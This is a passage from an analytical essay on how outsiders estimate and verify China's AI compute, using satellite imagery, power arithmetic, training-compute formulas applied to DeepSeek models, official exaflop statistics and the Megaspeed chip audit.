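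A finished building can still be empty, as some in China have been, and daylight images can't show how fast the fans are turning. Thermal images can help show whether equipment is running. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covered 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish active chillers and transformers from dormant ones.

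Repeated thermal images could show whether a site runs all week or only occasionally, which would help estimate the share of time its chips are in use. Estimating the site's power use in megawatts from its heat is harder, because surface temperature also depends on the weather and the type of equipment. SatVu's announcement does not compare its thermal imagery with the site's metered power use. Even perfect heat measurements would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving users.

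### Huawei's site at Horinger

In the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China. They examined three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so they probably held ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

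Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. The fourth building was complete by September, according to a local government notice, and Epoch AI expected it to start running in December, after three months of installing servers.

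Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the three active buildings at 170 MW. This is lower than their cooling capacity because Epoch AI assumes only 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the whole Horinger development area. Cottier and Bye use Huawei's sales over time, and a four-month delay between sale and use, to infer that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these chips equal 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000–141,000.

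The occupancy rate is a weak point in the estimate. The total would be about 107,000 H100e if every rack in the three buildings were full, and about 53,000 if half were. As a check, Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger would hold about 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but the check does not rule out a much larger or smaller total.

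The next table compares Horinger with another Chinese site, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), and with some of the largest American sites. Power here means the capacity of the computing equipment.

| Site | Power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
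| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |

China's Horinger data centre has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by compute, but only 7% of its compute, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei's chips perform far fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's. An analyst who compared the two sites by power alone would overestimate Horinger's relative compute by a factor of about two and a half.

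It is reasonable to assume that Huawei uses its own chips at Horinger. It is less safe to assume that the VNET site uses Huawei chips, because ByteDance may own and use that site. If the site's 221 MW powered B200s instead of 910Cs, it would have about 264,000 H100e, more than double Epoch AI's estimate. The cooling equipment could look the same either way, so satellite images that reveal a large data centre may not show whether it contains smuggled chips.

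They are also of limited use for checking China's total. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and think only the VNET site and another Huawei campus, in Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If they are right, most of China's AI chips are in smaller sites. Without Horinger and the VNET site, ChinaTalk's domestic total would still fill about 20 sites of Horinger's size, and the Institute for Progress's later total would fill about 40.

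### Without permits

In the United States, an analyst can often check an estimate against official documents. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so companies need permits that state the number of generators and the power of each. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. An analyst who had only the highest figure would have been 29% above Epoch AI's estimate.

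Epoch AI lists no air-quality permits among its evidence for Horinger. The estimate relies on the cooling model, company statements and assumptions about which chips were available, so a mistake in the cooling model would be harder to catch. Chinese local governments do publish some useful material, such as the completion notice for Horinger's fourth building.

The lack of permits hurts forecasts more, because a permit can reveal a building before construction starts. Satellite images still give considerable warning, since Horinger's buildings took about two years to go from an empty shell to nearly full operation. One more building was under construction there in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e, an estimate based partly on a report that the building can hold 100,000 AI chips. Permits would not identify the chips, however, because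 a generator can power any model of chip.

### Servers that Thailand could hardly power

Power can expose a false claim about where chips are, even if it can't give an exact count. In the Supermicro case, the servers reportedly went to a Bangkok company called OBON. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity, as Grunewald points out, and these servers alone would have needed over 100. The equation gives a similar result. If the servers contained the roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates, and each chip needed as much power as an H100:

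80,000 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 136 MW

If Thailand had 300 MW in total, OBON, a little-known company, would have needed 45% of it. This doesn't prove that the servers left the country, since they could have been in a warehouse or waiting for a new building. But investigators could ask OBON which building has the power and cooling for them. A company that really runs the servers should be able to identify the building, and a satellite image could confirm that the cooling equipment is there.

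The test works only where the claimed quantity is large compared with local capacity. Epoch AI puts one site in Johor, Malaysia, at 473 MW, so an extra 136 MW would attract much less attention there. Smugglers can also divide a shipment among several companies, each claiming a believable amount. And a building with enough power might be full of someone else's servers, so passing the test is weak evidence that the chips are where their owner says.

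### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021 is a test of how well outsiders can locate forbidden computing. Miners use warehouses of specialised chips to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and those who guess correctly earn new bitcoins. Citi Newsroom reports that China's share of the world's mining peaked at over three quarters in September 2019. The worldwide total of mining, unlike that of AI compute, is easy to estimate, because the public record of bitcoin transactions shows how quickly miners are solving puzzles. However, nobody can directly see where the miners are.

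The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated the locations of cryptocurrency miners from internet addresses. Miners usually join pools that share out the rewards, and several pools told the centre how much of their computing came from each country. The centre scaled up these figures to the whole world. According to its *Methodology*, the pools covered only 32–38% of the world's mining, and most had once had their headquarters in China.

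After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, worldwide mining fell by 38%, so many Chinese miners did switch off their machines. The Cambridge map showed no mining in China in July and August. *Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, put China's share of the world total at 22% in September and 21% in January 2022. Miners are unlikely to have secretly rebuilt an industry that large in a month, so some had probably kept mining undetected in July and August.

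The centre's own numbers suggest a better explanation. They imply that worldwide mining rose by about 16 exahashes per second between August and September, from about 121 to 137 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). China's recorded mining rose by 30, so recorded mining elsewhere must have fallen by about 14. Foreign miners had no reason to ship their machines to a country that had just banned mining, so those 14 exahashes per second were probably in China all along. If so, China still had at least 12% of the world's mining in August, when the map showed zero.

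Many miners had presumably used foreign proxy services, which made their connections appear to come from abroad, and later felt safe enough to switch to Chinese ones. The map also showed Germany with 3% of the world's mining and Ireland with 2%, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either. A similar map of AI use would have the same problem, because a Chinese engineer can connect to a data centre through a server in Singapore.

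Electricity records might not have revealed these miners either. Many used off-grid power and spread their machines across small sites. They managed this even though the Chinese government was trying to stop them and could inspect any building. Smuggled AI chips are at less risk inside China, where reselling them is legal.

The centre also estimated how much electricity bitcoin mining used by applying the chip equation in reverse, multiplying the known amount of computing by the power each machine needed. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explains that the original model gave equal weight to every profitable type of machine less than five years old, and so included too many old, inefficient ones. The centre cut its estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 terawatt-hours, so the first figure was 17% too high even though the amount of computing was known.

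Trade records helped to show that the model had assumed too many old mining machines. Neumueller took the weight of machines imported into the United States between March 2022 and March 2023, converted it to computing power using the specifications of recent models, and scaled the result up to the world. This gave an increase of 147 exahashes per second, compared with an actual increase of 131, so new machines could account for all the growth. An analyst could similarly use purchase records to identify the chips in a Chinese data centre, but owners who bought smuggled chips are unlikely to publish such records.

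## Inferring training and use from models and workloads

Even an exact count of China's chips would not show how much AI its companies train, because the same chip can train a model one month, run one for users the next and then sit idle. China's stock of chips kept growing in 2024. But according to ChinaTalk, many Chinese companies that had rushed to develop large models in 2023 stopped training new ones in 2024, and demand from users was still too small to keep the spare chips busy.

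Even a well-documented company can own far more chips than its AI lab uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Meta owned chips equivalent to 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025. About 1.7 million of these were running, and only 0.9 million served its AI lab. The other running chips did work such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

Analysts can also estimate a state's compute from what its chips produce. They can use a finished model to estimate roughly how much computation went into training it, and the amount of AI that people use to estimate roughly how many chips are running.

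### Six operations per parameter

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The standard estimate of the computation this takes is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model performs two operations per parameter when it processes a token, one multiplication and one addition. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the parameters that are active for each token.

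Epoch AI also estimates training compute from hardware, multiplying chip time by the chips' peak speed and by the share of that speed they reach, typically 30–50% in large training runs. If a developer publishes the model's size, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours, an outsider can use the two estimates together to calculate that share and check whether it is believable.

### Checking DeepSeek's figures

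The Chinese company DeepSeek published all three for its V3 model, which made American technology shares fall when investors noticed in January 2025 how little computing its models seemed to need. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips:

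6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 327 trillion operations per second per chip

The H800 has essentially the same arithmetic speed as the H100, which peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips therefore reached about a third of that peak, which is within the usual range. The table shows what other chip-hour totals would have implied for the same model and amount of text.

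| H800-hours | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 million | 200% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 50% | 25% |
| 2.788 million (declared) | 33% | 17% |
| 4.2 million | 22% | 11% |

Any figure below 0.46 million hours would have been physically impossible. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so the last column is arguably the fairer measure, and it shows the chips running well below their peak speed. Epoch AI got 23% of the 8-bit peak by assuming a slower version of the H800 and counting only the main training phase. It concluded that the real puzzle was why the run had taken so many chip-hours. Part of the reason is that the model's experts are on different chips, which must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI calculated that one step of this exchange could have taken 11 days of a 55-day run if DeepSeek had not scheduled it alongside the arithmetic.

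ChinaTalk nevertheless multiplied the declared hours by 1.5, reasoning that Chinese labs benefit from appearing to be efficient and to need few chips. That gives 4.2 million hours and implies that the chips ran at an even lower share of their peak speed. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting, and the arithmetic favours its view, provided that DeepSeek accurately reported how much text it trained on.

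That condition matters because outsiders can verify only one of the three inputs. They can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model's weights, but they can't check the tokens or the hours. If DeepSeek had used 22 trillion tokens and 4.2 million hours but published both figures a third lower, the chips would still appear to have reached a third of their peak.

The calculation also can't show which chips DeepSeek used. An H100 would give the same result as an H800, but exporting H100s to China has never been legal. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s it had. Many features of V3 make sense mainly as ways to cope with the H800's slow links between chips, which suggests that DeepSeek did use H800s but doesn't rule out that it used other chips too.

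*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the later V4-Pro, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. Its introduction, unlike V3's, does not give chip-hours. If the chips worked as efficiently as V3's, the run would have taken about 8 million H800-hours, which 10,000 chips could finish in about five weeks. Those 10,000 chips are less than 1% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted inside China. A published model therefore gives only a very low minimum estimate of a country's stock.

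### Experiments, failed runs and other models

DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training of V3 and, according to the technical report, excludes earlier research and experiments. The report also says that the final run never had to be restarted from an earlier point, but that doesn't rule out failed runs before it.

These omissions can be much larger than the run itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training of models it released. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's training cost about $5.6 million, while SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. CSIS relays a more detailed SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company, a hedge fund, had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, among other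 chips. Those 50,000 chips equal about 24,500 H100e and could provide 215 million H100e-hours a year, of which V3's declared training would take up 1.3%.

The declared hours also leave out work that other models contributed. DeepSeek refined V3 with answers from one of its R1 reasoning models, but did not count that model's own training. For V4, DeepSeek went further, training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding and then training a single model to imitate them. Multiplying the final model's parameters by the 33 trillion tokens leaves out the compute used in both steps.

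Later training stages are harder to estimate because they involve generating text as well as reading it. To turn V3 into the R1 model released in January 2025, DeepSeek had it attempt problems many times and rewarded the better answers. Epoch AI pieced together the scale of the main stage from DeepSeek's papers:

8,000 steps × 1,024 problems × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

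This is about a fifth of V3's main training. Epoch AI estimated that all the additional training cost around $1 million, but warned that it had partly guessed the number of problems per step from DeepSeek's earlier work. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Either Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times the actual cost, or DeepSeek's figure left something out.

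### Working back from users to chips

ChinaTalk applied the same kind of reasoning to the whole country in April 2026. It added up the AI work that Chinese companies do and estimated how many chips they would need for it. The calculation has four steps:

chips needed to serve users = 237,000 busy at any moment ÷ 55% = 431,000 H100e

chips needed for training = 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours = 128,000 H100e

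minimum installed = 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000 H100e

total stock = 558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 55% allows for quiet nights and spare capacity for busy periods. The 2,336 hours come from assuming training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation. The final 20% is meant to cover everything else, including chips in transit or in reserve. ChinaTalk considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. The central result nearly matches ChinaTalk's separate count of supply.

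Much of the 237,000 H100e is guesswork. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that build AI into their own software. ChinaTalk started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than ten billion. If each used only the minimum, OpenAI's business customers would need about 41,000 H100e at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. ChinaTalk added a rough allowance for other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of that total. It was least sure of the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial AI, which leave little public trace.

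The number of tokens a chip can process is just as uncertain. ChinaTalk assumed that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens each a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, 16 times the rate it used for businesses. The casual rate may be higher because short questions go to smaller models, but the choice of rate can determine the result. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official Chinese figure of 140 trillion tokens a day, which would require 7.3 million H100e at the business rate. At the casual rate it would require about 470,000, still twice ChinaTalk's total for serving users. Beijing may be exaggerating, or the figure may include input tokens, which take less compute to process than output tokens.

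### Allowing for idle chips twice

A more basic problem is that the last division counts idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, so it should divide the number of active chips by 20%. The 558,000 it divides instead already includes idle ones. The double counting is clearest for training clusters. ChinaTalk allows for their eight idle months when it calculates the 128,000, then lists training hardware "sitting idle between runs" among the reasons for the 20%.

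Spread evenly over the year, 298 million hours of training would keep about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 that serve users gives 271,000:

271,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

| Chips divided by utilisation | At 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 558,000 needed (ChinaTalk) | 5.6 million | 2.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 271,000 active | 2.7 million | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |

If China had 2.8 million H100e and only 271,000 were active, utilisation would be just under 10%, slightly below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The calculation would be consistent if the 20% meant the share of chips that companies had put into service, but then four-fifths of China's chips would be in storage, in transit or in reserve. Based on assumed installation delays, Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta had about 70% of their chips running at the end of 2025. At 70%, ChinaTalk's 558,000 would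 imply a stock of 800,000. The longer methodology ChinaTalk published with the article may justify the calculation, but the article's own definition does not.

Even with the division corrected, 1.4 million is not a good estimate, because the figure used for active chips is probably too low. ChinaTalk's supply count includes about a million H100e that Chinese firms use abroad, many of them rented. If only 271,000 chips were active in total, about three-quarters of the capacity abroad would be idle even if every chip inside China were switched off, and companies seldom pay for so much computing they don't use.

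The missing work is most likely training. Training accounts for only an eighth of the active chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, while Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and development. If Chinese companies split their computing equally between research and serving users, the active total would be 474,000 chips and the stock 2.4 million at 20% utilisation. That probably allows too much for research, because many of the 237,000 chips counted as serving users run recommendation and surveillance systems, which need less research than a frontier language model.

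The same step distorts ChinaTalk's projections for 2026. If the work of serving users grows fivefold, its method projects a stock of about 11 million H100e, because it assumes that four-fifths of the fleet will stay unused. Companies would surely use their idle chips first. With a stock of 2.8 million H100e, fivefold growth would raise active chips to about 1.2 million, or 44% of the existing stock, without any new purchases.

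### What a model's abilities reveal

When a developer publishes neither a model's parameter count nor its number of training tokens, analysts can try to infer training computation from the model's performance. For each of many tests, Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to training computation, using models whose computation is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the computation that would normally produce a new model's score, and combines the estimates. Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a comparison of Chinese and foreign AI, and called the results more speculative than its other estimates. In Epoch AI's database, the 90% interval for the most speculative entries spans a factor of 31 in each direction, compared with a factor of three for well-documented models.

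The method works best when the new model and the reference models use similar techniques. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train as DeepSeek's V3 but performed considerably worse. An analyst who used Llama as the reference for V3 would have concluded that DeepSeek used at least twice as much computation as it declared, and might have accused it of lying.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a better way to study how quickly this relationship changes. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, without assuming that more computation makes a model better. The probability-like curve they fitted is:

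expected score = σ(slope of the test × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-5 gets 2.65 on this scale and GPT-4.5 gets 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress among the best models. Yet GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

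CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a curve based on models two years older than the one being studied would give an estimate nine times too high. A curve based on more efficient models would give an estimate that is too low. Epoch AI judged in early 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency, so a curve based on those labs' latest models would have underestimated its training compute by a factor of about 1.7.

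DeepSeek's newer V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a successor to V3, on most measures.

Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses while answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that extra computation greatly improves results on some tests and barely changes them on others. A developer can therefore raise a score by letting the model work longer, and an analyst who ignores this may wrongly attribute the improvement to a larger training run.

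### Borrowed answers

Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, further weakens the link between a model's capabilities and the compute its developer used, because another developer did much of the computation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

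If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text used to train V4-Pro. Training on them would add about 0.1% to the model's training computation. Their effect on its abilities could be far larger, because Claude's answers contain reasoning that the company would otherwise have to develop through its own experiments. An analyst who estimated compute from the model's capability would then credit China with computation done in American data centres.

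### Estimating size from memory

Two recent methods try to estimate the number of parameters instead. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a model's answers to 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. Better techniques can make a small model reason like a large one, but an isolated fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, takes up space in any model. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size and found no significant sign that newer models store more facts per parameter. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives a lower bound on size from how well a model can continue famous books, which nearly all developers include in their training data. The bound held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size that Nikolić tested.

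Neither result fits easily into the training formula. Li's estimates have a 90% interval of about a factor of three in each direction, and they track total parameters better than active ones. V3 has 18 total parameters for every active one, while V4-Pro has 33. An analyst who knew V4-Pro's total size exactly but assumed V3's ratio would overestimate its training computation by about 80%, and would still not know the number of training tokens. If the ratio and the token count were each uncertain by a factor of two, and these errors were independent of each other and of the error in Li's size estimate, the combined uncertainty would be a factor of more than four.

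This effort is unnecessary for many Chinese models because their developers publish the weights. The methods matter most for models whose weights companies keep private, and those companies could interfere with the estimates. Nikolić assumes that developers are not trying to disguise a model's size. Li found that refusals to answer already lower some models' measured knowledge by tens of percentage points, so a company could make a model look much smaller by training it to decline obscure questions.

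## Testing declarations and finding what is undeclared

Nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if every figure in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Even if DeepSeek's account of training V3 is correct, outsiders can't learn anything from it about the company's other chips. An analyst can check a figure by comparing it with an independent measurement of the same thing, but omissions are harder to find because the analyst doesn't know where to measure.

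### Reported growth and night lights

Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Martínez compared official GDP with satellite measurements of night light for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Governments compile their own GDP figures but cannot alter the satellite data. If they all report honestly, a given increase in light should go with about the same increase in GDP whether or not courts, voters and journalists can check the ruler. In simplified form, with GDP and light in logarithms, the test is:

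official GDP = a × light + b × (light × autocracy score) + country effect + year effect

The country effect accounts for lasting differences, such as a habit of lighting motorways, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all countries, such as a new satellite. A positive b means that autocracies report more GDP growth for the same increase in light. If light grows by 10% everywhere, and free countries report 2.5% more GDP while autocracies report 3.4%, the autocracies' growth figure is about 35% too high. This is roughly the exaggeration Martínez found, and it means that an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

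Autocracies also differ from democracies in ways that could affect lighting, but the gap remained after Martínez allowed for many of these, including economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity. Two other results are stronger evidence of misreporting. The gap was largest in investment and government spending, where statisticians depend most on information from the state. It also appeared mainly after countries had become too rich for the World Bank's cheapest loans and so no longer gained from looking poor. A gap caused only by differences in lighting would be unlikely to begin at that point.

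The test gives an average for a group of countries, so it can't show that any particular one misreported. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), who also used night lights, concluded that China's growth may have been higher than the official figures. The test also misses exaggeration by a constant factor. A government that reports twice its true GDP every year still reports the correct growth rate, and the country effect absorbs the difference in level.

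### A provincial test for compute

For AI compute, an analyst could compare declared capacity with something officials don't control, such as the cooling equipment visible from above. The analyst could then test whether the same increase in cooling comes with a larger increase in declared capacity where officials gain more from reporting a high number or face weaker audits.

Too few states have enough AI compute for this. The United States has about 70% of the world's total and China roughly 15%, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). Chinese provinces are a better prospect, since mainland China has 31 provincial-level regions and some publish totals. Guizhou, in the south-west, declared more than 150 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) for 2025, according to China Daily (2026). *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide*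 (Jiangsu provincial government, 2026) gives 88.3 exaflops for that province, of which 65.5 are for AI.

Even 31 regions may be too few to detect exaggeration. Suppose 15 have strong reasons to exaggerate, 16 have weak ones, and the independent estimate for each region is typically off by 30%. The exaggeration would have to reach about 35%, the size Martínez found for GDP, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the estimates were typically off by 50%, it would have to reach about 65%. Newer chips could also be mistaken for exaggeration, because an ambitious province that buys them will truthfully report more compute for the same cooling.

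Analysts can also compare a province's own figures with each other. Guizhou says its computing power nearly tripled in 2025, an increase of almost 100 exaflops, or about 100,000 H100e if the figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. It reports a little over $3.1 billion of investment in computing facilities that year. That is about $31,000 per H100e, slightly less than Megaspeed paid per chip, so it would leave nothing for buildings and power. The reported computing power may be too high, or tenants may have bought many of the servers with money the province did not count.

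Another check is to add up the provinces' compute totals and compare the sum with the national total. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, found that China's national statisticians had been cutting local GDP figures by an average of about 5% of GDP because local officials exaggerated them. A provincial compute sum well above the national total would suggest either similar exaggeration or double counting.

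### China's 1,590 exaflops

China's National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, its term for AI compute, at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. This equals 1,590 exaflops. The number of H100s it represents depends on the length of the numbers in the calculation, since chips work faster with shorter ones:

16-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.895 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 million H100s

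8-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.8 million H100s

32-bit: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 24 million H100s

The last result exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reported the total without giving the numerical precision. A report on Huanqiu, the newspaper's Chinese-language site, labels the same figure "FP16", meaning 16-bit.

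The official total measures 16-bit speed, but the English article doesn't say so. H100e is based on 8-bit speed, and most AI chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the official total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100e. That is only 12% below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for the chips inside China, and well within that estimate's uncertainty. A reader who took the official total as an 8-bit figure would get 0.8 million and might wrongly conclude that Beijing was hiding a million H100e.

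This agreement suggests that the estimated size of the stock is roughly right, but it doesn't show whether Beijing counts smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's total is 1.36 million without them, and the official figure falls about midway between that and the total with them. The official total may also include some chipmakers' peak speeds that assume sparsity, which would make it too high.

The growth of the official total is harder to explain. China Daily (2025) quotes the head of the same agency, who put the total at 780,000 petaflops in August 2025, and Tao reports nearly the same figure for June, labelled 16-bit. The industry ministry's figures for 2026 are reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The last column assumes that all four totals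 are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| End of | Official total (exaflops) | Precision given | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 16-bit | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 16-bit | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | None | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | None | 2.21 million |

The official total rose by about 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025. Independent estimates of Huawei's shipments and of smuggling come to roughly 880,000 H100e for the whole year, and the smaller Chinese makers might add as many as 200,000. If the official figures are right, about three-quarters of a year's supply entered service in six months. The research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 exaflops by December, according to Tao. Data centres may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, or the agency may have begun to count more sites. The figures may also be exaggerated, but the rise of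 about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026 is plausible given independent estimates of Huawei's production and smuggling that year.

The figure of 1,590 exaflops can't be compared at all with the one for 2024. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), its annual report on digital development, gives 280 exaflops for the end of that year. That figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and covers all computing, including ordinary servers, so the almost sixfold difference doesn't measure growth.

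The ministry's utilisation figure has a similar problem. Xinhua reports that China used 71.4% of its computing facilities in June 2026 but does not define utilisation or separate AI from other computing. If the figure is the share of racks with servers in them, like the 76% reported for the Horinger area, it doesn't show how busy the chips are.

### The "dark pool"

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops with China's computing power on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The ministry's figure was over 6,000 times larger, and the article reported suggestions that China has a vast "dark pool" of compute.

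Much of the difference is again due to precision. The Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for tasks such as simulating the weather. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. If China's whole stock consisted of H100s, its 64-bit total would be:

1,882 × 67 ÷ 989.5 ≈ 127 exaflops

Particle's *China Claims 1,882 Exaflops of AI Compute, Far Above Public Tallies* reports expert estimates of 120 to 230 exaflops for this kind of total. The true figure could be lower, because many AI chips, including the H20, are far worse at 64-bit arithmetic than the H100.

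The remaining factor of about 400 comes from coverage. The Top500 lists only 500 machines, whose owners choose to submit results, and China has submitted few new ones in recent years. A data centre that rents out AI chips has little reason to take part. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, noted the same mismatch when China's declared total was 197 exaflops and the Top500 total was 5.24. The 1,882 exaflops equal about 1.9 million H100e, close to what independent estimators had already counted, so this comparison provides no evidence of a hidden reserve.

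### Megaspeed's missing chips

An inventory check is a more direct test because inspectors look for the chips in person. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

The number of imports comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records up to November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. In mid-November Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not say how many chips it had found.

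Nvidia may have missed the gap at first because its list was incomplete. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg finding that the count Nvidia gave American officials of chips Megaspeed had bought through other hardware companies was 50,000 too low. If the inspectors worked from the same records, they could have found every chip on the list while more than a third of the total was elsewhere.

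Timing might explain part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If they arrived after the inspectors' visit, they could account for up to 35% of the missing chips. But Nvidia now says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, so it is unclear how Megaspeed got them. The ban is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier account. In November 2025, Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

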